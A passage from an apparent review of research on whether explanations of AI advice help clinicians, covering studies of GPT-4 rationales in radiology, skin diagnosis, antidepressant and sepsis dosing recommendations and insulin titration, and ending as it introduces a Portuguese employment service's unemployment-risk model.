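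Xu and colleagues also made their melanoma classifier more robust to differences in skin tone. With standard training, the classifier had a 9.1-point gap in accuracy between light and dark skin, and a training method that penalised such gaps reduced it to 2.1 points. The gap in lay people's own accuracy fell from 3.3 points without the model to 1.7 with it, though the change was not significant. All participants benefited from this robustness, whichever explanation they saw.

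The rationales are also out of date, because the researchers ran the experiments between March and September 2024 and several generations of language models have succeeded GPT-4V since then. A newer model might describe a lesion more accurately, or argue more persuasively for a wrong diagnosis. How developers use a model may matter more than which one they choose. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have made the rationales sound more confident. A developer could prompt a model to flag when the image does not fit the classifier's label, or to list the evidence against that label. Such a prompt might have given lay people some warning about the mole that GPT-4V described as a melanoma.

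## Reading scans with a language model's reasoning

In the skin disease experiments, primary care physicians seemed to benefit least from a model's advice when it came with a written rationale. But Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* that radiologists did best when a language model explained its diagnosis step by step.

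### The experiment

Each of 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 patients online in late 2025, which gave 2,020 assessments. The radiologists averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. The cases came from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case included a history of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed in a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

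The researchers randomly assigned them to work without help or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, in a version from early 2024:

- a bare diagnosis, with no explanation or a brief one that mostly repeated the history;
- a differential diagnosis, which lists five possible conditions from most to least likely, each with a short justification;
- step-by-step reasoning, in which GPT-4 named one diagnosis and went through the findings that supported it.

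The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in. They report how much the radiologists' accuracy differed from that of the group without help, shown here in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals.

| Advice | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | – | – |
| Bare diagnosis | 24 | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Differential diagnosis | 30 | 65% for the first answer, 80% for the whole list | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
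| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

Radiologists who saw a language model's step-by-step reasoning did 7.2 points better than those who saw only its diagnosis (p = 0.040) and 9.7 points better than those who saw a differential diagnosis (p = 0.004). The first result is fragile because its confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points, and Spitzer and colleagues report that it was no longer significant after they adjusted for experience, IT skills and similar characteristics (p = 0.081).

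GPT-4 alone did better than the radiologists in every group. As in the skin disease and flat-pricing experiments, people would have been right more often, on average, if they had copied the model.

### Better reasons or better advice

Asking GPT-4 for its reasoning also changed its answers, so the experiment was not quite a same-model comparison. GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 patients correctly with step-by-step reasoning and 15 without. One more correct answer in 20 raises radiologists' accuracy by 4.5 points if they follow correct advice about 90% of the time and would all have misdiagnosed that patient otherwise, and by less if some of them would have been right anyway. At equal model accuracy, the benefit of the reasoning would therefore be between 2.7 and 7.2 points.

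Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this difference in two ways. They first restricted the analysis to cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in all three forms. On those cases, radiologists were right 77.6% of the time without help, 89.6% with a bare diagnosis, 95.8% with a differential and 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning's lead over the bare diagnosis shrank to 4.4 points and was not significant. The percentages suggest that only eight of the 20 cases were left, so this analysis could easily have missed a real benefit. They then kept all the cases and adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. After this adjustment, the reasoning still had a significant advantage over the bare diagnosis (p = 0.016).

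A 2.7-point benefit would not make up for the lower accuracy of the emergency physician's explained tool, but a 4.4-point benefit would.

### When the model was wrong

The next table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's. For the differential, it counts only matches with the first condition on the list.

| Advice | Right diagnosis, sound explanation | Right diagnosis, flawed explanation | Wrong diagnosis, sound explanation | Wrong diagnosis, flawed explanation |
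|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Differential diagnosis | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | no such cases | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists notice and correct GPT-4's errors. LMU, the Munich university where several of them work, adds in a press release that short answers can lead to misplaced confidence. The table supports this for the differential diagnosis but not for a diagnosis alone. Radiologists followed wrong advice about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time with a diagnosis alone.

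Most of the gain over the bare diagnosis came from cases in which GPT-4 was right. With step-by-step reasoning, radiologists reached the correct diagnosis by agreeing with GPT-4 in at least 0.80 × 90.8% = 72.6% of all cases, compared with at most 0.75 × 90.1% = 67.6% with a bare diagnosis. These cases therefore account for at least five of the 7.2 points. In the earlier formula, the radiologists benefited from a higher A and probably a higher p, with no sign of a large change in q.

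The second column also gives reason to doubt that the radiologists checked the reasoning closely. They accepted a correct diagnosis 94.0% of the time when the steps contained errors and 90.8% when they did not. If they had used the reasoning to decide whether to trust the diagnosis, errors should have lowered acceptance. They may have recognised the disease themselves and ignored the faulty steps.

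The differential did badly even though doctors are used to working with one. The right condition was first on GPT-4's list in 13 cases and second in another three, so it was often on the list when radiologists chose the wrong one. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from considering other conditions, but that can't explain why radiologists passed over the second item. A simpler possibility is that the first item was often nearly right. GPT-4's list for a woman with a melanoma that had spread from her eye began with "metastatic carcinoma", which is the wrong kind of cancer but fits most of what the scans showed.

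### Difficult cases and specialists

The pattern changed little with the difficulty of the case. Spitzer and colleagues divided the cases into the ten that unaided radiologists found easiest and the ten they found hardest. In both halves, radiologists given step-by-step reasoning tended to do better than those given a differential diagnosis or no help.

Among the 57 who practised general radiology, step-by-step reasoning was significantly better than the differential (p = 0.011), but its advantage over the bare diagnosis fell just short of significance (p = 0.0504). The researchers also analysed how 66 radiologists with a subspecialty, such as neuroradiology, did on cases from their own field. Compared with no help, step-by-step reasoning raised their accuracy by 13.0 points (p = 0.003), a bare diagnosis by 7.9 (p = 0.057) and a differential by 3.7 (p = 0.351). Some radiologists belong to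 both groups, and each subspecialist had only a few matching cases. The results give no reason to think subspecialists need the reasoning less than generalists do, but the experiment included only radiologists.

### Why the physicians who saw skin images did not gain

Chance may explain part of the contrast with the skin disease experiments. Xu and colleagues found that physicians gained 8.1 points less from a written rationale than from a bare prediction, while the radiologists gained 7.2 points more. The results differ by 15.3 points, with a rough 95% interval from 1 to 30. GPT-4 gave better answers in the step-by-step group, and subtracting even a point or two for that would make the interval include zero.

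A difference in accuracy between the models probably does not explain the contrast, if the contrast is real. The skin classifier was right about 79% of the time in the experiment, and GPT-4 was right 80% of the time when it gave its reasoning.

The form of the explanation matters among radiologists: it was assigned at random, and they did worse with a differential than with step-by-step reasoning. Length was not the cause, because the differentials were slightly longer, averaging 209 words against 189. The skin rationales differed from both because GPT-4V was told to justify a label that another system had chosen, whereas GPT-4 made the radiology diagnoses itself. No experiment has given the same doctors both kinds of text.

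Specialist knowledge is a plausible cause. The radiologists were reading the kind of image they work with every day, while the primary care physicians could rarely name the skin diseases unaided. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study from Seoul National University Hospital that examined this. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest imaging cases with suggestions and rationales from a language model. Better rationales lowered the odds that a reader would reject a correct suggestion by 21%, but raised the odds of accepting an incorrect one by 71%. Greater expertise lowered the odds of accepting an incorrect one by 46%. In one case, the model mistook a tumour of the lung's lining for a sarcoma, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. The model's rationale had scored four out of five for quality.

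The radiologists also had more to check the text against. They had a patient history as well as the scans, and GPT-4's steps referred to both, while a skin rationale referred only to a single photograph. Neither experiment varied how much information the doctors had to check against, and the doctors who had more of it also knew more, so the effects of information and expertise can't be separated. To separate them, a study would have to show radiologists and other doctors the same scans and rationales, with and without the history.

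### Arrows on chest X-rays

An experiment that did compare specialists with other doctors found that the other doctors benefited more. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, recruited 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant reviewed eight X-rays with written findings and a suggested diagnosis. For a random half of the cases, arrows pointed to the area that supported the diagnosis. A radiologist had written all the advice and drawn the arrows, but the researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from a radiologist.

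The analysis covered six of the eight cases. Arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the internal and emergency physicians (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among the radiologists (p = 0.120). This is weaker evidence of a difference between the groups than the title suggests. Only the first effect was significant, but the two are just 2.3 points apart, and the researchers' statistical model included no test of whether the benefit depended on specialty. The radiologists were also right so often that they had little room to improve.

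All the advice was correct, and participants counted as accurate if they agreed with it, so the experiment could measure p but not q. The result would have been the same if the arrows had made doctors agree more often with any advice, right or wrong. Gaube and colleagues think their participants would have accepted wrong advice too, because doctors in their earlier study with the same X-rays often did. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* reports a later study in *Radiology* suggesting that physicians may rely too much on AI when it points to a specific area of an X-ray.

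These results fit with those from Seoul. Explaining a model's advice can help less specialised doctors more than specialists when the advice is correct, and harm their decisions more when it is wrong. Doctors who are less likely to notice a model's errors need it to be more accurate.

### Ten clinicians, ten reactions

Averages can also hide differences between people with the same job. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine British sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a foetus from an ultrasound image of its head. The participants did this for 65 images without help, then with a model's estimates, and then with explanations as well, with at least a day between stages.

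The explanations showed parts of the image beside similar parts of training images, with heat maps, so a clinician could see that the head looked like one of a known age. The model worked by making such comparisons, and the four comparisons it displayed accounted for 80% of its reasoning on average. The explanations therefore described the model much more faithfully than most post hoc explanations do.

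The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimates (p = 0.008). It fell to 14.3 with the explanations, but this further change was not significant (p = 0.6). The model's average error was 9.4 days. With the explanations, six clinicians improved, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6. Treating these as ten paired changes gives an average improvement of 1.4 days, with a 95% interval from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

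Clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them tended to improve (r = −0.74 between perceived helpfulness and change in error). But nothing the researchers measured beforehand, including age, experience and opinions about AI, predicted who would benefit, so a hospital could not use those traits to decide which staff should see explanations. It could try the explanations with each clinician, although some of the variation between the ten clinicians was probably chance.

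The clinicians' comments suggest how explanations can make estimates worse. After seeing the explanations, one clinician whose error rose by 4.4 days lost interest in the model's predictions and stopped looking at them. Another, whose error barely changed, wrote that evidence of the model's accuracy was the only explanation they needed. Sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, so they had no training in judging age by appearance and little basis for deciding whether two pieces of skull were similar in ways that indicate age.

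### Reasons the model may not have used

Nicolson and colleagues' explanations described the model well but were hard to check. A doctor can often check a language model's rationale, but it may not describe how the model reached its answer, even when the same model gives both, as GPT-4 did in the radiology experiment. In the example that Spitzer and colleagues print, GPT-4 gives the diagnosis in the first sentence and the steps afterwards. Because a language model writes from beginning to end, the written steps could not have produced the diagnosis, although GPT-4 may have used the same findings internally. Spitzer and colleagues cite Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) on this problem and accept that unfaithful explanations are of little help in verifying a model's reasoning.

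A radiologist diagnosing a patient has to verify whether the diagnosis is right. The woman in the example had been blind in one eye for years, and scans showed a mass in the eye socket and many more in her liver. GPT-4 diagnosed a melanoma that had spread from the eye and listed these findings. The radiologist can look for the masses and judge whether they fit the diagnosis. If they do, they support it whether or not GPT-4 relied on them, which is why Fok and Weld give faithfulness so little weight in individual decisions. The radiologist can also reject a bad step, such as the one headed "Pathological Confirmation", because the history records only that surgeons removed the eye partly to obtain tissue, and includes no result.

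However, true statements can support a false conclusion, since the same findings may fit several diseases and a rationale can omit evidence against its answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied this with 46 dermatology physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Each physician first answered 16 questions alone. They then saw a language model's answer and its cited sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with physicians correcting 110 wrong answers and abandoning 23 right ones.

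| Situation | No source seemed to support the model | At least one source did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: switched to the right answer | 34.0% | 76.9% |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept the right answer | 92.0% | 34.8% |

Checking the sources was sensible, because the model was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters found support and on 65.8% of the others. But when a wrong answer seemed to have support, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues did not assign support at random or show any group the answers without sources, so the study can't establish how many of those 15 errors the citations caused. Still, these specialists followed wrong advice just after examining the evidence for it.

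Faithfulness also matters to the hospital that chooses the model. Suppose a language model explained the predictions of the heart failure model that relied on pacemakers, but its rationales cited an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs instead. When those signs were present, the radiologist could confirm them and treat the patient correctly, but neither she nor the hospital would have any reason to suspect that the model relied on pacemakers.

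## Choosing a drug or a dose

In the diagnostic experiments, researchers could usually score an answer because they knew what the patient had. When they study treatment decisions, they seldom know which choice was best. If a depressed patient recovers on one drug, nobody learns whether she would have recovered sooner on another. Researchers therefore compare clinicians' choices with experts' opinions, or measure how much a model's advice changes those choices.

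### Antidepressants for five invented patients

Doctors largely choose antidepressants by trial and error. *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder* (2026), a systematic review, puts the response rate with this approach at about 42% to 53%. *AI-assisted prediction of differential response to antidepressant classes using electronic health records* (2023) notes that average response rates are similar across drug classes, although individual patients vary widely, and that a drug may take 4 to 12 weeks to show an effect.

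Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, tested whether a model's advice would improve these choices. They recruited 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, for an online experiment with 17 scenarios based on five invented patients. Each patient had already tried one antidepressant without success and had a medical reason to avoid certain others. In five scenarios, the clinicians chose a drug without advice. In the other 12, they saw a recommended drug at the top of a list of five. The researchers had made up the recommendations, so that eight were correct and four were wrong, and they presented them in four ways:

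- with no explanation;
- with a placebo, a sentence saying only that recommendations were based on patients' diagnosis codes;
- with a feature-based explanation, which highlighted four aspects of the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction;
- with a heuristic explanation, which gave prescribing rules from two specialists, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia.

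Five experts in psychiatric drugs rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as best (1), fair (0.5) or worst (0). A clinician's score for each patient was the experts' most common rating of the drug she chose. A clinician who always chose the recommended drug would have averaged 0.667. The clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice and 0.356 with it.

Wrong advice lowered the clinicians' average score to 0.299 (p = 0.002). Correct advice raised it to 0.384, but this improvement was not significant (p = 0.366). The last column below, calculated from the published scores, gives the share of recommendations that must be correct for clinicians to do as well with advice as without it.

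| Explanation | Score with correct advice | Score with wrong advice | Share that must be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 | 61% |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 | 100% |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 | 70% |
| Heuristic | 0.390 | 0.327 | 48% |

Clinicians did worst when wrong advice came with a feature-based explanation, the only kind of explanation with which they scored significantly lower than they did unaided (p = 0.004). Jacobs and colleagues conclude that explanations can make over-reliance worse, but testing this requires comparing wrong advice with and without the explanation. Scores were 0.036 lower with it, with a rough 95% interval from 0.10 lower to 0.03 higher if the two averages are treated as independent. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice harms treatment choices and that feature-based explanations do not prevent the harm, but only weak evidence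 that they add to it.

The heuristic explanation did best when the advice was wrong. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when people can verify the answer, because a psychiatrist can check whether a prescribing rule applies to the patient. But the differences between the explanations were not significant. The placebo result is also a reason not to read much into the last column, since an empty sentence probably did not wipe out the benefit of correct advice.

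The clinicians also ignored most of the correct recommendations. Following one would have scored 1, but they averaged 0.384. Clinicians not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those extremely familiar with it. The more familiar clinicians rated the advice as more useful and were more confident, yet they used it less and scored lower.

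### What the experts' ratings can establish

These scores measure agreement with five academics from the north-eastern United States. Three of the five could make a drug "best" even if the other two rated it worst. The same ratings defined which advice was correct, so the model's lead over the clinicians was part of the design and is not evidence of whether a real model would prescribe better than they do.

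The scores can also exaggerate small differences between treatments. Suppose a drug the experts rate best would help 52% of similar patients, and a drug they rate fair would help 48%. A clinician who picks the fair drug loses half her score, but her patient's chance of responding falls by only four percentage points.

A simple model shows how much agreement is worth. Suppose there are two drugs, and the experts prefer the one that is better for the patient with probability e. A clinician agrees with them with probability m, whether or not they are right. Her chance of choosing the better drug is then

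e·m + (1 − e)(1 − m).

If advice raises m, the rate of agreement with the experts, by 10 percentage points, the chance of a right choice rises by (2e − 1) × 10 points, where e is how often the experts are right. The gain is eight points if the experts are right 90% of the time, two points if they are right 60% of the time, and nothing if they are right half the time. An experiment that finds a 10-point gain in agreement can't show which of these is true.

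The harm that Jacobs and colleagues found from wrong advice is more likely to reflect real harm than a gain in their scores would be to reflect real benefit. Experts can often recognize an unsuitable drug even when they can't tell which of several suitable ones would work best. In one scenario, the wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, and published guidelines also advise against that choice.

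### Fluids and vasopressors for sepsis

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its organs. Intensive care doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but nobody knows the best doses for a particular patient. The AI Clinician system recommends doses of both. It uses vital signs and laboratory values to sort patients into 750 groups, then searches old records for the combination of doses that seems to reduce deaths most in each group.

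Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, studied how this advice affected 86 intensive care doctors. Each doctor prescribed an hour's fluids and vasopressors for 12 patients from a set of 24 real records. For some patients, the doctors saw only the record. For others, they also saw the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI Clinician's doses, or the AI Clinician's doses with an explanation. The researchers measured how far prescriptions moved, in either direction, from those doctors wrote for the same patients after seeing only the record.

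| Extra information | Change in fluids (ml per hour) | Change in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (p = 0.872) | 0.04 (p = 0.201) |
| AI doses | 90 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 (p = 0.010) |
| AI doses with explanation | 85 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) |

Explaining the AI's suggested doses did not make them more influential. Doctors took about 80 seconds per patient in every condition, and their ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not predict how closely they followed explained advice. The results also don't establish that doctors trust an AI system more than they trust their colleagues, because the other doctors' doses came from actual practice and differed in size from the AI's. The two kinds of advice therefore had different scope to change the doses doctors chose.

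Advice also made the doctors' prescriptions vary more from one another when the suggested dose was higher than the dose they would otherwise have given, and less when it was lower. A hospital that wants consistent treatment might therefore get less consistent treatment for some patients. No one knew the right doses, so the experiment could not show whether any of these changes would have helped a patient.

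The explanation may have had no effect because it showed why the patient was placed in her group, while the doctors wanted to know why patients in that group should receive more fluid. It listed the five measurements on which she was most typical of the group. Some of the doctors commented that these measurements made no physiological sense as reasons for the dose.

### Accepting part of the advice

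In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 American intensive care clinicians to think aloud while they used a rebuilt version of the AI Clinician. Each clinician chose treatments for four real patients from hospital records, at moments the researchers had picked because the system's advice differed from what most doctors had done. The clinicians had no advice for the first patient. For the second they saw a recommendation in words, and for the third they also saw a chart of the measurements that determined the patient's group. For the fourth they saw a chart of five possible treatments, with the system's score for each and how often doctors had chosen it.

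The clinicians agreed with the system on both drugs in 33% of decisions made without its advice and about 42% made with it, whether or not the advice included an explanation. The advice also seemed to influence decisions in which they didn't fully follow it. Their agreement with the treatment that most senior physicians in the study chose unaided fell from 63% to 50% when they saw advice. They adopted the system's full recommendation in only six of the 36 decisions where they departed from that treatment after seeing advice. Neither change in agreement was significant in this small sample.

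The recordings suggest what was happening. Sivaraman and colleagues divided the clinicians into four groups:

| Group | Clinicians | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision without using the advice |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted some parts of the advice and rejected or delayed others |
| Consider | 3 | Either followed the advice or overrode it, depending on how sure they were |
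| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of the advice every time |

One negotiator agreed that a patient might need a vasopressor but wanted to give fluids first and wait a couple of hours. An experiment that counts only acceptance and rejection would record this as a rejection, even if the patient later received the drug. Others accepted the choice of drug but not the dose. The system sometimes recommended 75 ml of fluid over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her".

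The explanation could itself lead a clinician to reject the advice. In one case, the system recommended fluids, and the chart listed a low level of blood urea nitrogen, a marker related to kidney function. The clinician could not see why the low level would favour fluids over vasopressors, and rejected the recommendation. The objection to the chart was reasonable, but it was not necessarily a reason to reject the treatment, because the level only helped to explain how the system had grouped the patient. Another clinician had expected the system to rely on a different measurement and spent time guessing where the recommendation came from.

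The chart of alternative treatments came closer to what the clinicians needed to know. One clinician had wanted to restart vasopressors but changed her mind after seeing that few doctors had done so for similar patients. Others disliked this information because it might steer inexperienced staff towards common mistakes. The clinicians rated the system 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the measurement chart than with words alone (p = 0.018). But they always saw the charts later in the session, so familiarity with the system may have raised the rating.

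Fok and Weld list the study by Sivaraman and colleagues among those in which a person and a system together did no better than either alone. The study could not have shown that they did better, because nobody knew which decisions were right. It used real patients and compared the clinicians' decisions with three standards: the system's advice, the treatment each patient had actually received, and the majority view of the senior physicians. For one patient, the system recommended more fluid and no change in vasopressors, while the original doctor had done the reverse.

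Agreement with guidelines is also an unreliable way to judge a recommendation. Several participants dismissed recommendations to start vasopressors because guidelines say to give fluids first. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that some evidence favours giving vasopressors early and that expert opinion has been moving that way. A model that only repeats the guidelines also has little to offer these clinicians.

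The system's own test results do not settle who was right. The researchers estimated the value of its advice from past patients by computing

V = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Rᵢ indicates whether patient i survived, and the weight wᵢ is larger when her treatment was closer to what the system advised. The result was 83.8 on a scale from −100 to 100. But if doctors tended to give certain doses to patients who were already recovering, a model that recommends those doses will score higher even if the doses did not cause the recoveries. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia records arose in a similar way.

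### Recognizing a dangerous dose

The right dose for sepsis is unknown, so researchers have also asked whether doctors can recognize a clearly wrong one. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician treated six patients and chose doses before and after seeing advice that supposedly came from an AI system. For two of the patients, the advice was unsafe, defined as an extreme overdose or underdose.

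The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out automatically, and 29% of the safe ones. They either stopped or asked for a senior opinion on 92% of the unsafe recommendations. When the nurse argued for an unsafe dose, the physicians changed their minds only 5% of the time. They did much better than the clinicians in the respiratory failure experiment did with biased predictions, but the errors here were extreme by design. "Safe" meant only that a dose was not extreme, so some of the physicians who stopped a safe recommendation may have been right to do so.

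A physician can also reject a recommendation but still move her dose towards it. Festor and colleagues calculated the weight of advice, the measure used in the flat-pricing experiments, and found that it did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. The same weight changes the dose more when the advice is extreme. Suppose a physician would give a vasopressor dose of 0.10 and moves a fifth of the way towards the advice. She ends up at 0.11 if the advice is 0.15, but at 0.20, twice her original dose, if it is 0.60.

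Every recommendation came with four kinds of explanation, including the most influential features and the predicted change in the risk of death. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) recorded where 19 of the physicians looked. They looked at the AI's screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe (p = 0.002). Almost all of the additional looks went to the recommendation itself. Each explanation received an average of 94 looks with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. The physicians apparently recognized a dangerous dose from the recommended dose and what they already knew about the patient. No group worked without explanations, so the explanations may still have helped a little.

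### Insulin doses

A hospital can observe the effect of insulin much sooner than that of an antidepressant, because staff measure blood sugar several times a day. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied a deep-learning model that recommends insulin doses at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai. Four junior and four senior clinicians chose doses for 40 patient records, first without assistance, then with the model's dose, and finally with the dose and an explanation. The rounds were at least a week apart. Three specialists set a reference dose for each case.

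| Assistance | Average distance from the specialists' dose (units) | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Model's dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Model's dose with explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

Clinicians who saw the model's dose with an explanation chose doses significantly closer to the specialists' than clinicians without assistance did (p < 0.01). They also agreed with the specialists more often, meaning that they changed the dose in the same direction and by an amount within 20% of the specialists' change. The agreement rate was 81.92% with the dose alone and 84.83% with the explanation. The dose alone reduced the error by 0.13 units and the explanation reduced it by a further 0.12, but neither reduction was significant by itself. These figures don't support He and colleagues' suggestion that explanations may be indispensable in some settings because the model's dose contributed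 little without one.

It is also unclear how much the explanation contributed to the improvement, because every clinician saw it last, when assessing the same 40 records for the third time. The improvement in accuracy was significant among the junior clinicians but not among the senior ones, whose confidence still rose. With four people in each group, one unusual clinician could change the result.

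Even if the explanation's benefit is real, a drop in the model's accuracy at a new hospital could cancel much of it. The model's average error was 0.997 units at Zhongshan and 1.116 units at two other hospitals, where the patients were about 11 years older. That increase of 0.12 units is as large as the apparent benefit of the explanation. Clinicians would not carry all of the extra error into their doses, so the loss would not exactly match the benefit. Still, the comparison suggests that a dosing model that stays accurate at a new hospital could be about as useful as one that comes with explanations.

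He and colleagues put unusual effort into making the explanations medically sensible. They first estimated how much each feature, and each pair of features, contributed to the recommended dose. Specialists then supplied rules that the explanations had to follow. In one example, a patient's lunchtime insulin fell from six units to three, and their blood sugar after lunch then rose. The revision changed this combination from a reason to lower the next dose to a reason to raise it. The share of items that specialists judged fully correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%.

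However, the rules changed only the explanation, not the dosing model. If the model really had lowered the dose because blood sugar rose, the revised explanation hid a fault that the original had exposed. A clinician reading the revised version would have more reason to trust a model that was no better. The same danger arose with the language model's rationale for the predictions based on pacemakers.

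The clinicians paid attention to the content of the explanations. For ten cases, the researchers replaced the explanations with faulty ones, made by shuffling which feature had which effect. The benefit of assistance then shrank and sometimes reversed, particularly for junior clinicians. The researchers measured benefit with a score that combines accuracy and confidence, so it is unclear how much the doses got worse. It is sensible for a clinician to lose confidence after reading a nonsensical explanation, but this may also lead her to reject a good dose.

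### Evidence that a treatment works

*Explaining decisions without explainability* (McCradden and Stedman, 2024) argues, as London does, that doctors need evidence that a treatment works, not an account of how it works. It calls for the same kind of evidence for AI tools as doctors have for drugs, including which patients the evidence comes from and what side effects to expect. This argument favours the robust model only if someone has shown that following the model helps patients, and none of the sepsis or antidepressant experiments above shows this.

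McCradden and Stedman also describe two patients whom a model predicts are equally ready to leave hospital. One lives near the hospital and could easily return, while the other lives in a rural area and is less likely to seek care. A doctor might reasonably discharge only the first. She would not learn this from an explanation of the prediction, because the patients differ in what would happen if the prediction were wrong.

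Fok and Weld propose that a person relies on a system appropriately if she accepts its advice when she can expect the system to do better than she would, and rejects the advice otherwise. This standard does not depend on how each case turns out, so it suits treatment, where even a recovery does not prove that the doctor chose well. The best basis for that expectation is a trial that compares patients' outcomes.

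Some of Sivaraman and colleagues' participants wanted that, and one said that a favourable study in a leading medical journal would change their view of the system. The researchers describe a vicious circle in which clinicians won't follow a system without a successful trial, and a trial can't succeed unless they do. Partial acceptance is a further problem because, if doctors give the recommended fluids but delay the vasopressor, a trial tests a mixture of the system's plan and their own.

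Such trials also have to be large. If about half of patients respond to antidepressants, researchers need about 1,570 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of five percentage points in the response rate. They might need many more to test an explanation. If it changes the prescription for one patient in ten and raises that patient's chance of responding by 10 points, the average gain is one point, and the trial needs about 39,000 patients per group. This helps explain why researchers settle for vignettes and expert ratings, and it suggests that an explanation's effect on treatment will often be too small to measure directly.

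Researchers can test the model itself more cheaply with existing records. *Validation of Machine Learning-Based Individualized Treatment for Depressive Disorder* (2021) reports a target trial emulation, in which researchers analyse such records as if they came from a planned trial. In data from Taiwan, the antidepressants that a model would have selected had failure rates 8% to 18% lower than those of usual or randomly selected treatment. Treatment failure matters more to patients than whether a model agrees with experts, but doctors did not assign the drugs at random, so differences between the patients may account for some of the benefit. The analysis also assumes that doctors would prescribe what the model selects, whereas the clinicians in the experiment by Jacobs and colleagues mostly did not.

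Insulin dosing would be an easier place to run a real trial. He and colleagues cite a 2023 proof-of-concept trial in which their group tested how its dosing system affected patients' blood sugar. A larger trial could randomly assign wards to receive the dose alone or the dose with an explanation, and count dangerously high and low readings over the following days. Adding a third group with a simpler, readable dosing model would allow the trial to compare the two models.

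## Judging which jobseekers face long unemployment

The patients in the treatment experiments were already ill, but public employment services try to act earlier, by predicting which newly unemployed people are likely to stay out of work for a year or more. Counsellors have to act before anyone can check the prediction. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) describes how services in several countries predict this risk from details such as employment and benefits history, and prioritise support for those at the highest predicted risk.

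One service tested whether seeing the reasons for a model's rating helped its counsellors judge which jobseekers faced long unemployment. The test took place during ordinary work with real clients, unlike the experiments on diagnosis and treatment.

### The service and its model

The service appears to be Portugal's IEFP, though the researchers describe it only as a public employment service in the European Union. The counsellors' screens were in Portuguese, and *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022) describes a system at the IEFP that rates people's risk as low, medium or high. Counsellors then assign them to retraining, résumé help or job-search training. *Human-Machine Systems vs. the Unemployment Spell* (Daum, 2019), a teaching case about the IEFP, adds that Portuguese law required the service to spend more on people at high risk.

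*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) reports the experiment, which ran from October 2019 to June 2020. The model combined many decision trees and used 95 variables, 89 describing the jobseeker and six describing the job centre. When someone registered, the counsellor saw the model's rating and either kept it or replaced it with her own. She then stated her confidence in the final rating on a scale from 1 to 5.

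The researchers randomly chose three of six job centres, with 79 counsellors, to receive explanations along with the model's ratings. The other three, with 77 counsellors, received ratings from the same model without explanations. The explanation for a high rating listed the six variables that had most raised the person's predicted risk. For a low rating it listed the six that had most lowered it, and for a medium rating three of each. The six centres recorded 44,882 registrations during the experiment.

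### Reading a list as a causal story

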